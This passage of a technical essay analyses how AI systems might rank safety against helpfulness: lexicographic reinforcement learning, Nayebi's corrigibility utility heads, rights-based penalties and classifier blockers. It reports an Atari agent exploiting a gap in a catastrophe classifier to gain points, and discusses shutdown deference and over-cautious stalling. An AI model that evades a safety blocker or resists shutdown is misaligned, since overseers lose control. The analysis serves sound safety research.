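This has the same form as Bowling and colleagues' formula for a single reward, but r is now a list, and a matrix Γ replaces the discount factor. The matrix lets higher-ranked entries affect lower-ranked ones, but not the reverse. In the Safety First version, nothing matters after a disaster, so an agent that has caused one has no reason to prevent a second. That may suit human extinction, but it is a poor model of most harms.

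They illustrate the idea with a small grid that an agent crosses in four steps. Leaving a green, red or blue square carries a 10% chance of disaster, and grey squares pay rewards. From the green square, the best policy goes left, which is safer, and gives up the high rewards on the right. From the red square, both directions are equally safe, so the best policy goes right for the reward. An agent that passes through one risky square has a 90% chance of staying safe, compared with 81% for two, and no reward is large enough to make up for that difference.

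### How a ranking differs from a limit

Safe RLHF also gives harm a special status, but it limits only average harm. Suppose an assistant can give a harmless reply worth 0 points or a harmful one worth 1 point, and the developer allows harm in 10% of replies. The best policy then gives the harmful reply at random 10% of the time, while a lexicographic policy that ranks safety first never gives it.

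Shakerinava and colleagues prove that, when later events count for less than earlier ones, a lexicographic problem always has a policy that never randomizes and is best from every starting point. Constrained problems lack both properties. For a chat model with a limit on average harm, the best answer to one user can therefore depend on how many other users ask dangerous questions. The two kinds of problem differ because constraints violate both the Independence and Continuity axioms, while lexicographic preferences violate only Continuity.

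A developer who imposes a limit also has to know what limit is achievable. Shakerinava and colleagues compare routes to a target when the shortest one crosses an unsafe area. With a modest penalty for risk, or a limit above zero, an agent can cut through part of the area. A lexicographic agent and an agent with a limit of zero both go around it. But if every route crossed the area, no route would meet a limit of zero, while the lexicographic agent would take the route with the least exposure.

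### Algorithms, thresholds and slack

Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári (1998), in *Multi-Criteria Reinforcement Learning*, gave an early algorithm for lexicographic problems. They considered it most useful when a problem has several equally good solutions and a second criterion can be used to choose among them. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, explain how it handles objectives that rarely tie. The designer gives each objective except the last a threshold, and the algorithm treats any value above the threshold as equal to it.

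With thresholds, the compromise in the silent friend example, asking an acquaintance, can win under a lexicographic order. If privacy comes first with a threshold of 4, asking an acquaintance and declining both count as 4 on privacy, and opening the accounts counts as 0. Usefulness then decides between the first two, and asking an acquaintance wins because it scores 4 and declining scores 0.

However, thresholds make learning harder. Standard methods assume that the best total reward from any situation is the next reward plus the best total from the situation that follows. This assumption fails with a threshold, because whether an agent still needs to improve on its first objective depends on how much reward it has already collected. Tercan and Prabhu found that earlier thresholded methods can fail on a common type of task, in which the main objective is to reach a goal and the others measure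 the quality of the route. Some agents never reached the goal. They instead adjust the policy directly, improving the most important unsatisfied objective while trying to preserve those ranked above it.

Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib (2015), in *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, replaced thresholds with slack, which is how far an agent may fall short of the best achievable value on one objective in order to do better on the next. In Tercan and Prabhu's example of a journey, a threshold requires arrival within 30 minutes, while slack allows a trip up to 20% longer than the fastest possible one. Wray and colleagues introduced slack because they found a strict order "too rigid", since it would rule out a large saving that carried a minimal risk. They proved that their algorithm converges if the designer chooses suitable slacks, but Tercan and Prabhu report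 that such slacks are generally too small to reflect what users want.

In *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022) developed two families of algorithms with firmer guarantees. In the first, the agent estimates each action's long-run value under every reward. It keeps the actions whose value under the first reward is within a small tolerance τ of the best, then narrows that set using the second reward, and so on. Skalse and colleagues prove that this process converges to a lexicographically optimal policy if there are finitely many situations and actions, the agent tries every action in every situation infinitely often, and a few standard conditions hold.

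They also require τ to be smaller than the smallest difference between any two actions' values, which a designer usually can't know in advance. They presumably mean the smallest nonzero difference, because a literal reading would rule out exact ties, and without ties the second reward would never matter. For any tolerance τ, they prove that the eventual loss on the first reward is at most τ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With τ at 0.01 and γ at 0.99, the agent could lose up to 1 point. A similar bound holds for the second reward but not for later ones.

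The second family trains a policy directly. It improves the first reward, then improves the second while requiring the first to stay within a tolerance of the level it reached. Like Safe RLHF, it enforces this requirement with adjustable multipliers, so each update follows a weighted sum. The ranking of the rewards comes from how the weights change during training. This family has the same convergence guarantees as the ordinary algorithm it builds on, though some of those algorithms are guaranteed to reach only a local optimum.

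The experiments show two problems with strict priority. In one experiment, agents crossed a large grid with unsafe squares while random pushes moved them off course 10% of the time. The safest agent, which used the first type of algorithm, earned no reward. Skalse and colleagues do not explain why, but random pushes make most routes at least slightly risky, so staying away from the goal may have been safest. Two agents that used the second type earned the most reward and were about as safe as most of the competing methods.

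In the other experiment, agents drove a car through a busy intersection, and none had noticeably fewer collisions than an agent acting at random. The lexicographic agents still learned to reach their destination more often. Skalse and colleagues call this failing "gracefully", since the agents at least improved on the second objective, but it would be alarming in a real car. If no available option is safe, a lexicographic agent chooses the most useful of the least unsafe ones, so a designer who would rather stop the car has to provide for that separately.

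### Ranked preferences for language models

In *SPA*, Huang, Wang and Zhang (2026) applied lexicographic priority to language models, to make a model put harmlessness or honesty before helpfulness without human labels. The model writes several responses to each prompt, scores them from 1 to 10 on both values, and uses the scores to write a refined response. The team keeps a prompt only if the refined response beats every earlier one on both values, and discards prompts on which the scores vary too much.

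The remaining responses become training pairs. In each pair, the preferred response scores higher on the primary value or, if the two tie, higher on helpfulness. The scores are whole numbers, so ties are common enough for helpfulness to matter. Huang and colleagues then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on pairs drawn from 300 or 400 prompts per dataset, and GPT-4o scored the results on 500 test prompts.

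| Test set and primary value | Primary score before | Primary score after | Helpfulness before | Helpfulness after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeRLHF, harmlessness | 9.62 | 9.90 | 5.23 | 7.14 |
| WildGuard, harmlessness | 8.22 | 8.85 | 6.09 | 6.22 |
| HoneSet, honesty | 6.30 | 7.75 | 7.75 | 7.83 |

Both values improved on every test set. But when the team took the model trained on SafeRLHF prompts and tested it on WildGuard instead, harmlessness rose to 9.29 while helpfulness fell from 6.11 to 5.26, which a strict priority allows.

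It is less clear that the ranking caused the gains. The refined response beats the others on both values, so any weighted sum with positive weights would also rank it first. The values can conflict only in pairs of earlier responses. Huang and colleagues also trained models on pairs ranked by weighted sums. With 90% of the weight on harmlessness, the model matched SPA's harmlessness score of 9.90 but scored 6.17 for helpfulness, compared with SPA's 7.14. However, they seem to have built those pairs without refined responses, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the ranking. Harmlessness was also lower when its weight was 80% (9.30) than when it was 60% or 70%, which suggests that the results are noisy.

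The training loss weakens the priority too. It weights each pair in proportion to a power of the difference between the two responses' total scores, where the total is harmlessness plus helpfulness. Suppose the preferred response scores 9 for harmlessness and 2 for helpfulness, and the rejected one scores 5 and 6. Both total 11, so the pair has a weight of zero, and the model learns nothing from the preferred response's four-point advantage in harmlessness.

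### Nayebi's five utility heads

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, applies the idea to corrigibility, which means that an AI system lets people correct it or shut it down. Nayebi objects that RLHF gives no guarantee that obeying a shutdown command will outweigh doing well at the task. The proposed alternative has five separate utility heads, in descending order of priority:

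1. Deference is +1 if the assistant waits for a person's approval, and −1 if it acts without approval or shuts itself off.
2. Switch access is 0 if the assistant leaves people's ability to shut it down unchanged, and falls as low as −1 if it changes that ability.
3. Truthfulness is +1 if everything the assistant says is true, and −1 otherwise.
4. Caution is 0 if the assistant leaves its ability to achieve a range of other goals unchanged, and falls as low as −1 as it changes that ability.
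5. Task usefulness can take any value between −B and B.

Nayebi studies these heads in a simple game. The assistant proposes an action, may send a message, and then acts, waits for approval or shuts itself off. If it waits, a person decides whether to let it proceed. Neither the assistant nor the person can see the whole situation.

Nayebi calls the combination of heads lexicographic, but computes it as a weighted sum:

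$$U=\alpha_1U_1+\alpha_2U_2+\alpha_3U_3+\alpha_4U_4+\alpha_5U_5,\qquad \alpha_1>\alpha_2>\alpha_3>\alpha_4>\alpha_5>0.$$

The weights must also satisfy three conditions, where c is the smallest penalty, other than zero, that the caution head can give:

$$\alpha_1>\alpha_3+\tfrac12\alpha_4+B\alpha_5,\qquad \alpha_3>\tfrac12\alpha_4+B\alpha_5,\qquad \alpha_4>\frac{2B}{|c|}\,\alpha_5.$$

According to the theorem, the best policy under these conditions always waits for approval, preserves the off switch, tells only the truth and has the smallest possible impact. It pursues the task only within those bounds.

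Suppose B is 1, c is −0.1 and the task weight is 1. The weight on caution must then exceed 2 × 1/0.1 = 20. The smallest whole-number weights are 21 for caution, 22 for truthfulness and 23 for switch access. The weight on deference must exceed 22 + 10.5 + 1 = 33.5, so it is 34. The weights grow roughly in proportion to the bound on task usefulness.

| Task bound B | Deference | Switch access | Truthfulness | Caution | Task |
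|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34 | 23 | 22 | 21 | 1 |
| 10 | 313 | 203 | 202 | 201 | 1 |
| 100 | 3,103 | 2,003 | 2,002 | 2,001 | 1 |

No weights would be suitable for a task whose usefulness has no upper limit. Halving the smallest caution penalty would double the weight required for caution.

These weights do not enforce the stated order between every pair of heads. In the first row, complete loss of switch access lowers the sum by 23 points, while a lie lowers it by 44, because truthfulness falls from +1 to −1. If the assistant could save the off switch only by lying, telling the truth and losing the switch would score higher, although switch access ranks above truthfulness. This case does not arise in Nayebi's proof because, in the game, waiting for approval never disables the switch.

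The design still keeps the usual advantages of separate heads, and a developer can read the exchange rates directly from the weights.

### The gambles a weighted sum accepts

Suppose a risky option gains g points of a lower-ranked value but has a probability p of losing L points of a higher-ranked one. If the higher value has weight λ and the lower has weight 1, a weighted sum favours the risk whenever

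$$p<\frac{g}{\lambda L}.$$

Like the million-point penalty for catastrophe, a finite λ cannot rule out every such risk. A true lexicographic order rejects the option for every p above zero. *BSO* (2026), a paper on safety training for language models, describes the same limit. It subtracts a constant C from the reward of any unsafe response and obtains strict safety only as C goes to infinity.

A weighted sum with finite weights can reproduce a lexicographic ranking of responses when their scores are certain. Huang and colleagues prove this for SPA, where a weight above 20 on the primary value is enough when scores are whole numbers from 1 to 10. But with a weight of 21 on harmlessness, a rise in helpfulness from 1 to 10 would outweigh a risk of up to 5.4% that harmlessness falls from 9 to 1. Their proof is about ranking individual responses and does not cover such gambles.

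Nayebi's theorem excludes small gambles for only some heads. It excludes them for deference because there is never any uncertainty about whether the assistant is waiting for approval. With the weights in the first row of the table, acting without approval always lowers total utility by more than the lower heads could raise it.

For caution, Nayebi's theorem assumes that penalties come in a finite number of sizes, and it sets the weight according to the smallest. This assumption rules out small gambles. The penalty depends on the assistant's beliefs, so a small chance of a large side effect would normally produce a small penalty. If a penalty of 0.05 were possible, it would subtract only 21 × 0.05 = 1.05 points, and the assistant would accept it to raise task usefulness from −1 to +1.

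The argument is weakest for truthfulness. Suppose the assistant is 99% sure that a file has a backup. If it says so, a person will approve a task worth 1 point, and if it stays silent, the person will refuse and it will earn 0. The 1% chance of a false statement subtracts 0.44 points from the weighted sum, so making the claim still scores higher, but a lexicographic assistant would stay silent. Nayebi's proof replaces each false sentence with a true one or with silence, but an assistant that cannot see the whole situation doesn't know which of its sentences are false. The theorem therefore also seems to require that the assistant make only claims it can verify.

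Nayebi extends the result to many rounds, but only under very demanding conditions. The advantage of behaving safely now must exceed a bound on everything the assistant could gain later. Nayebi notes that raising the top weight cannot satisfy this requirement if the discount factor γ is at least one half, and suggests capping rewards.

The limit on γ is much lower, because the condition also applies to caution. Caution's margin is at most |c|α₄. The weights on the four safety heads add up to more than 4α₄, so the bound on later rewards is more than 8α₄γ/(1 − γ). With c at −0.1, γ must be below about 0.012, so the assistant would have to value the next round at about 1% of the current one. Even if the smallest penalty were −1, γ would have to be below one ninth. Without a tighter bound on later rewards, the guarantee covers only agents that almost ignore the future.

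### When a tiny risk decides everything

A true lexicographic order avoids these gambles, but many people would want to accept some of them. Suppose suggesting a mutual acquaintance has a one-in-a-billion chance of exposing the silent friend's affairs, and declining has none. Strict priority for privacy requires the assistant to decline, however worried the user is. Strict priority also justifies any amount of effort to reduce risk, so an assistant that ranked safety first could keep checking a pancake recipe for hidden dangers and never answer. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that lexicographic objectives suit only values that cannot be traded off, and that such cases may be uncommon.

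Strict ranking also makes the lower values nearly irrelevant. If a learned safety model scores one reply 0.8312 and another 0.8311, the difference is almost certainly noise, but it determines which reply is chosen, regardless of helpfulness. A very large finite weight has nearly the same effect. With a weight of one million on privacy, an error of 0.00001 in the privacy score outweighs nine points of helpfulness.

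A developer could treat any risk below one in a million as zero. This is sensible for one conversation, but small risks add up over many. If an assistant handles a billion conversations, each with a one-in-ten-million chance of disaster, the expected number of disasters is 100, even though the risk in each conversation is below the threshold.

Strict priority is easier to defend when it ranks what the assistant does ahead of what might happen as a result. Whether a reply contains instructions for making a nerve agent is close to a yes-or-no question, and nearly all ordinary replies tie on it, so helpfulness can decide among them. Nayebi's deference head works this way. However, the rule doesn't cover indirect routes to the same harm, and a classifier still has to judge borderline replies.

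Slack lets lower-ranked values affect more decisions, but it also brings back a crude exchange rate between values. If privacy ranks above usefulness, an agent will give up privacy for any gain in usefulness, however small, until it reaches the limit of the slack. After that, it will give up no more privacy, however large the gain. The designer still has to justify where that limit is set.

Slack can also make a choice depend on irrelevant options. Suppose the slack on privacy is 0.6.

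| Reply | Privacy | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 |
| B | 9.5 | 2 |
| C | 9 | 3 |

The agent keeps replies within 0.6 of the best privacy score, which leaves A and B, and picks B because it is more useful. If A becomes unavailable, the best remaining privacy score is 9.5, C is within 0.6 of that, and the agent picks C. Comparing replies two at a time would be worse because it would create a cycle in which B beats A, C beats B, and A beats C.

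### Hard choices under a strict ranking

Hausner's theorem drops Continuity but keeps Completeness, so a lexicographic order still ranks every pair of options. If honesty comes first, the order ranks a slightly more honest reply above a much kinder one, even if a reader finds the two incomparable. The order also fails the small-improvement test, because two replies tie only if they score the same on every value, and any improvement to one then breaks the tie. A developer who adopts strict priority because values seem incommensurable removes the exchange rate between them, but replaces it with a rule that one value always takes precedence.

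Developers don't have to choose the order themselves. Hüyük, Zame and van der Schaar (2022), in *Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences*, propose a way to learn ranked rewards from an agent's preferences. This could identify a stable order of priorities where people have one. But if someone puts honesty before kindness in a medical conversation and does the reverse at a funeral, the method would have to take context into account to learn their priorities.

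A ranking also can't settle a conflict between two concerns that share a rank. The silent friend may be in danger, so protecting the friend's privacy could threaten the friend's life. A developer who puts both privacy and life under safety needs another rule to choose between them, usually a sum or an average. Nayebi's caution head, for example, averages the assistant's effects on a set of other goals. With ten goals, eliminating the ability to achieve one incurs the same penalty as reducing the ability to achieve each by a tenth.

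## A separate penalty for violating human rights

A developer who ranks safety first still has to decide what counts as unsafe. Bajgar and Horenovsky (2023), in *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation*, propose taking the answer from law. They want every AI system to respect negative human rights. These rights protect people from interference, and they include the rights to life and property and the right not to be tortured. They leave out positive rights, such as the right to education, because providing these is mainly the state's job.

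In Bajgar and Horenovsky's design, a model estimates the risk that a plan would violate somebody's rights, and a penalty gives that estimate priority over the system's task. They did not build such a system, so the evidence for and against it comes from related work.

### Predicting a verdict

Written rights are too abstract to settle most practical questions. Bajgar and Horenovsky therefore count a behaviour as respecting human rights if a particular adjudication system, such as a court, would judge that it does. The court asks which rights are at stake, whether the behaviour interferes with them, and whether the law justifies the interference. The risk model has to predict the court's judgment before the AI system acts.

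Case law is an obvious source of training data because it pairs descriptions of behaviour with verdicts. Bajgar and Horenovsky count more than 60,000 judgments from the European Court of Human Rights alone. But past defendants were mostly people, companies and governments rather than AI systems, and old judgments can reflect old prejudices. The model would therefore also learn from statutes, legal commentary, human feedback on the system's plans and observations of what people avoid doing. For some robots, a simple rule to keep a minimum distance from people might be enough.

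Predicting the court's rulings has proved difficult. According to *The Judge Variable* (2025), a 2016 model was right 79% of the time on 584 cases, but critics got lower accuracy when they applied similar methods to more cases. A 2019 study reached 82% on about 11,000 cases, and later work on 20,000 had more modest results. *Toward Human Rights Benchmarking for LLMs* (Thais, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) tested three leading language models on scenarios about the right to water. They scored about 50–57% overall, and among the questions with fixed answers they did worst at detecting violated obligations. Newer models may do better, and the right to water is partly a positive right, a kind of right this proposal would leave out.

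Courts mostly hear disputed cases, and most of an AI system's plans would be easier to judge. But the proposal requires much more precision. To be 95% confident that a system violates rights in fewer than one case in 1,000, a developer would need to check about 3,000 representative cases and find no violations.

### The size of the penalty

Let R_max be the most reward the system could ever earn from its task, and p the highest risk of a violation that the developer will tolerate. The penalty for a violation is then

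$$L=\frac{R_{\max}}{p}.$$

Bajgar and Horenovsky describe p as the probability with which the system should respect the right, but the formula works only if p is the tolerated risk of violating it. Suppose the maximum reward is 100 and the system should respect a right 99.9% of the time. Dividing 100 by 0.999 gives a penalty of about 100, so the system would accept a 50% chance of killing someone to gain 51 points. Dividing by the tolerated risk of 0.1% instead gives a penalty of 100,000.

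A plan with task reward R and risk q has a total score of R − qL. At a risk of 0.1%, the expected penalty is 100, which equals the whole task reward. Any riskier plan scores below zero even if it completes the task perfectly, so it ranks below doing nothing, provided that doing nothing is safe and scores zero.

Below the tolerated risk, the system still trades safety for task reward. Suppose a delivery vehicle has four options.

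| Option | Task reward | Risk of killing someone | Expected penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay parked | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Slow route | 40 | 0.001% | 1 | 39 |
| Fast route | 95 | 0.05% | 50 | 45 |
| Reckless route | 100 | 0.2% | 200 | −100 |

The vehicle takes the fast route for another 55 points, at 50 times the risk of the slow one. The risk on this single trip is almost four times the annual risk Bajgar and Horenovsky calculate for an average American vehicle, about 1.3 deaths per 10,000 vehicles. A developer would presumably want a much lower tolerance. But with a tolerance of one in ten million, the penalty would be a billion points, and the vehicle would stay parked because it would lose 10,000 points even on the slow route.

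### A ceiling on the task and a limit on risk

The penalty is a fixed number, so a large enough task reward can outweigh it. If the reckless route earned 300 points instead of 100, its total would be +100 and the vehicle would take it. Bajgar and Horenovsky therefore suggest capping the task reward.

The ceiling has to include everything the system could earn, including from later tasks. Suppose an assistant can earn up to 100 points in each of a million future conversations, and one violation would earn it one extra point in each. Even after a penalty of 100,000 points, the violation would raise its total by 900,000.

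Some tasks have no natural ceiling. Bajgar and Horenovsky imagine an owner who wants as many happy descendants as possible. A developer could compress the scale so that 100 descendants score 90 and 1,000 score 99. The owner may prefer a 25% chance of 1,000 descendants, which averages 250, to a 50% chance of 100, which averages 50. On the compressed scale, the averages are about 25 and 45, so the system would choose the 50% chance of 100. A ceiling can distort ordinary decisions like this even when no one's rights are at stake.

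Bajgar and Horenovsky also want the system to block any plan whose estimated risk, weighted by severity, exceeds a very low threshold. If the threshold is an expected penalty of 10, the vehicle cannot take the fast route, whatever the reward, but it can take the slow route, which still loses a point for its risk.

The threshold also matters when no option is safe. If every route carries at least a 30% risk, the penalty affects the choice only through the differences in risk between routes, and the vehicle would accept an extra 0.05% risk for 60 more points. A threshold excludes all of these routes, so the vehicle has to ask a person for help or do nothing. That works if it is parked, but not if its brakes have failed at full speed.

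### Injuries and people on one scale

To calculate one expected penalty, the system needs a measure of how bad each violation is. Bajgar and Horenovsky propose a severity scale on which a risk of cutting off someone's little finger counts for less than an equal risk of killing them, and an equal risk of killing several people counts for more. The scale measures different injuries in a common unit, so it is a clear case of commensuration.

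Suppose a death has a penalty of 100,000 and a lost finger has a penalty of 1,000. With a threshold of 10 on the expected penalty, the system may take a 0.01% risk of killing someone or a 1% risk of cutting off a finger. If penalties add up, a hundred lost fingers count as exactly as bad as one death. Someone can agree that death is worse than losing a finger and still deny that any number of lost fingers is as bad as a death.

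Courts already put numbers on violations when they award damages, and Bajgar and Horenovsky suggest that legal penalties could help set the scale of the penalty for an AI system. *How Much is a Human Right Worth?* (2026) presents a benchmark for predicting the European Court's awards for non-pecuniary damage, meaning harm other than financial loss. But a court awards damages after finding that somebody broke the law, and being willing to pay does not make the act lawful. An AI system would weigh the same figure against the benefits when planning, and may risk a violation whenever the expected benefit is higher.

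Bajgar and Horenovsky do not specify how to combine risks to different people, but the simplest method is to add them. The penalty never falls below zero, so extra care for nine people cannot offset harm to a tenth, as it can under Safe RLHF's averaging. But the system can still move risk from one person to another. If one plan exposes nine people to a 0.001% risk of death each, and another exposes only a tenth person to a 0.008% risk, the second has the lower expected penalty, even though the tenth person bears eight times the risk that anyone faces under the first.

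### Rights that courts weigh and rights they do not

Most human rights are qualified, so the law allows some interference with them. When free speech conflicts with privacy, for example, a court weighs the two in the circumstances of the case, often using a proportionality test. A few rights are absolute. Bajgar and Horenovsky give the example of freedom from torture, which courts do not weigh against other rights or the public interest.

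For qualified rights, the predicted verdict already includes much of the weighing. Suppose the silent friend's life may be in danger, and a court would probably find that opening the friend's accounts was justified. If the model estimates a 5% risk of a violation and the penalty for violating privacy is 1,000, the expected penalty is 50. The assistant opens the accounts only if doing so adds more than 50 points to its task reward.

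Declining has no penalty even if the friend dies, because failing to rescue someone does not interfere with their right to life. This resolves the conflict between privacy and life that a strict ranking left open when it gave both values the same rank. However, the friend's survival now counts only as part of the task, under the same ceiling as ordinary helpfulness.

If every available plan might violate someone's rights, the choice depends on the penalties. Suppose an assistant moderates a forum where one user has posted another's medical history as part of a political argument. Removing the post might violate free speech, and republishing it in a digest might violate privacy. If the assistant must do one or the other, it compares the two expected penalties and any difference in task reward. It cannot report that the two options are incomparable. Bajgar and Horenovsky point out that a court's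 final decision cannot be "maybe", and a predicted risk of 50% expresses doubt about the verdict, not a third kind of verdict.

Absolute rights fit the design less well. Bajgar and Horenovsky argue that an absolute right need not stop a system from acting under uncertainty, because the legal penalty for violating it is unconditional but finite, so the system can use ordinary expected-value calculations. This is a reasonable way to handle tiny risks, but it means the right is no longer absolute. If torture has a penalty of one million and each death a penalty of 100,000, a system that must either torture one person or kill eleven will choose torture. Some people would agree with that choice, but the system reached it by weighing torture against other harms, which courts refuse to do.

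The ceiling on task reward prevents the system from choosing, for the sake of its task, an action that is certain to cause torture when a harmless alternative exists. To keep the right against torture absolute in other cases, a developer would need a separate rule that excludes torture outright instead of assigning it a penalty.

### Blocking an act instead of pricing it

Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, suggested training a model to block unacceptable actions. They argued that blocking can work better than a large negative reward because an agent might make up for the penalty with larger rewards later. They did not test the idea but cited an experiment that compared the two approaches.

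In that experiment, *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) trained agents to play three Atari games and designated certain events as catastrophes. In Pong, for example, a catastrophe was the agent's paddle going near the bottom of the screen. A person watched each new agent for about four hours and blocked catastrophic actions, and a classifier then learned to do the same. Other agents received a penalty for catastrophes but were not blocked after the initial period. In Pong and Road Runner, this penalty was larger than the highest reward an agent could get in a game.

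The penalized agents kept causing catastrophes at a low rate. In Pong, the main cause was forgetting. Even after an agent had mastered the game, its probability of choosing a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and 30%. The agent stopped attempting catastrophes completely only when the team froze its learning and made it always choose its top-ranked action. The penalty formula assumes that an agent reliably maximizes its score, and these agents did not. They were small by current standards, so their error rate is weak evidence about newer systems, but they show that a correct penalty does not guarantee correct behaviour.

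The classifier prevented every catastrophe in Pong and Space Invaders. In Road Runner, where losing a life on the first level counted as a catastrophe, it reduced deaths from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame. An earlier version failed after 16 million frames, when the agent found a place to die that the classifier did not recognize as dangerous. Dying at the right moment let the agent replay part of an easy level for more points.

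Bajgar and Horenovsky warn about this kind of failure. A system that pursues only its task, with a separate module that sometimes blocks it, has an incentive to look for gaps in the module. They would rather train the system on the task reward and the penalty together. That would not have closed the gap in Road Runner, however, because a penalty based on a faulty risk estimate has the same gaps as a blocker based on that estimate. The blocked agent also received a penalty whenever the classifier caught it, but a death that the classifier missed was neither blocked nor penalized.

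*Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Makarova and Abbas, 2025) expresses the norm as a logical formula instead. A norm might require an agent to reach a goal without entering a hazard, with a probability of at least 85%. The agent chooses the action with the most reward among those that keep the probability at or above 85%. No amount of reward can justify going below that level. Extra safety above it earns nothing, so a policy that satisfies the norm 86% of the time and earns slightly more reward beats one that satisfies it 99% of the time.

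They proved that the basic version of their algorithm stops at a policy that no single permitted change of action can improve. They tested it on two problems, with four and six situations. With random exploration added, at most 42 of 100 runs found the best permitted policy for the harder norm in the larger problem.

*Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (Dargasz, 2025) describes a system that stores explicit reasons for an agent's duties. The agent delivers packages across a bridge in a small simulated world. A person in the water gives it a reason to attempt a rescue, and a person on the bridge gives it a reason not to push them off. A simulated judge teaches the agent to put rescue first. When no rescue takes priority, a shield blocks any move whose estimated risk of pushing someone off the bridge exceeds 0.8.

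In 1,000 test episodes, the agent rescued someone in all 631 episodes in which a person was in the water. Its two duties conflicted in 44 episodes, and it pushed people off the bridge 44 times. An agent trained on a weighted sum pushed nobody and also completed its rescues, because it learned that it had time to wait for the bridge to clear. Dargasz objects that this agent relied on how long a drowning person survives in this particular simulation. That is a good reason for caution about using the agent elsewhere, but if there is time to wait, waiting is better than pushing someone into the water.

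The reason-based agent ignores probabilities when ranking its duties, a limitation Dargasz acknowledges. In tests that always began with a conflict, Dargasz raised the chance of drowning at each step to 30%. The agent still rushed to the rescue every time, pushing someone off the bridge in 450 of 1,000 episodes and saving the drowning person in only 413.

The shield also depended on familiar conditions. When Dargasz moved a person from one bridge to another without retraining the network that estimates risk, the agent pushed someone 438 times in 1,000 episodes and detected no conflict of duties. The weighted-sum agent also pushed someone 195 times in the new setting, and it reached its destination less than half the time.

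### Compensation behind the cut-off

A blocker prevents task reward from justifying a forbidden action, but the value of the task can still influence what the blocker forbids. Saunders and colleagues describe starting with a very cautious cut-off and raising it until the agent can learn its game. This sets one balance between missed catastrophes and needless blocks for all later decisions, instead of a separate balance for each action. A developer whose assistant refuses too many requests would be similarly tempted to raise the tolerated risk to people's rights.

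Compensation can also occur inside the risk estimate, even when no task reward enters the calculation. Suppose a company asks an assistant to publish ten customers' stories, and only nine of them have consented. A model that scores the plan as a whole may treat the nine consents as strong evidence that the plan is lawful, which offsets the missing one and puts the risk just below the cut-off. Scoring each customer's story separately would avoid this.

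### What a separate rights signal can keep

Keeping the rights penalty separate from the task reward lets a developer train the risk model on its own evidence and update it after a new court ruling, and it lets regulators audit that model separately. Bajgar and Horenovsky want regulation to require the constraints, with shared technical standards, so that a cleaning robot and a trading program could have different goals but face the same kind of test. The penalty can also give rights priority over the task, as long as the task reward stays under its ceiling and the risk estimates are accurate.

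A separate signal protects each person separately only if the developer also limits the risk to any one individual. A limit of 0.001% would exclude the plan that puts a 0.008% risk on the tenth person. It would still allow a plan that exposes a million people to a 0.0009% risk of death each, with nine expected deaths, so the developer would also need to limit the total risk.

The signal also loses the reasons for a limit. A court's judgment explains why an intrusion was or was not justified, but a risk of 0.02% does not show whether the uncertainty is about the facts, the law or the justification. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) addresses part of this problem by having people and language models assess the reasoning behind forecasts for 30 recent European Court cases. A developer could require the risk model to name the right at stake and the justification it predicts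 a court would accept. An affected person could then dispute that justification, which is hard to do with a number alone.

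## Reward ensembles that can decline to rank

A system with a rights penalty ranks every pair of plans, even when a court could reasonably decide either way. A single reward model, a weighted sum of heads and a lexicographic order do the same, because all of them assume Completeness. Some philosophers and decision theorists would drop that assumption, so that a system could report that neither of two options is better, nor are they equal. One proposal replaces the single reward model with several and ranks two options only when all the models agree on the order.

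### Preferences without Completeness

Even von Neumann and Morgenstern had doubts about Completeness, according to Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*. Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, developed a theory that parallels theirs but does not assume that people can compare any two options. Later, Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2001), in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, proved that a set of utility functions can represent such preferences. If preferences between gambles satisfy the other standard axioms, and the outcomes meet a technical condition, there is a set 𝒰 of utility functions such that

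$$p\succsim q\iff \sum_o p(o)\,u(o)\;\ge\;\sum_o q(o)\,u(o)\quad\text{for every } u\in\mathcal{U}.$$

Each utility function in the set ranks all gambles by their average utility, and the chooser has a preference only where the functions agree. If the set contains one function, this is the case described by the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. A lexicographic order also gives each outcome several numbers, but it compares them in sequence, so it ranks every pair of outcomes.

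The theorem leaves open why a person would have several utility functions. Hájek and Rabinowicz (2021) offer an explanation in *Degrees of commensurability and the repugnant conclusion*. Often no single way of weighing the relevant considerations is correct, and each admissible weighting produces a permissible ordering of the options. One option is better than another if every permissible ordering ranks it higher. Two options are equally good if every permissible ordering ranks them equally, and incomparable if the orderings rank them differently.

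On this account, incomparability comes in degrees. Hájek and Rabinowicz find it plausible that neither Einstein nor Bach was the greater genius. They find it easier to favour Einstein over Chopin and easier still over Schumann, and they think he was obviously a greater genius than Salieri. They call one option "almost better" than another if nearly all permissible orderings rank the first above the second.

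### An ensemble that needs unanimity

Wang suggests building this idea into AI agents with an ensemble of reward models that weight the same objectives slightly differently. Ensembles usually combine their models' outputs by vote or average to get a more accurate answer, but here the agent would prefer one option to another only if every model scored it higher. If every model scored the two options equally, the agent would be indifferent. If the models' rankings differed, the agent would identify the choice as hard.

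Wang's example is choosing between a holiday in Lisbon, which is cheaper, and one in Barcelona, which has Gaudí's architecture. Wang gives no numbers, but suppose each city gets a score out of 10 for value for money and another for architecture. Model 1 puts 60% of the weight on value for money, and Model 2 puts 40%.

| Option | Money | Architecture | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barcelona | 5 | 8 | 6.2 | 6.8 |
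| Lisbon | 8 | 5 | 6.8 | 6.2 |
| Lisbon, slightly cheaper | 8.5 | 5 | 7.1 | 6.4 |
| Lisbon, much cheaper | 10 | 5 | 8.0 | 7.0 |

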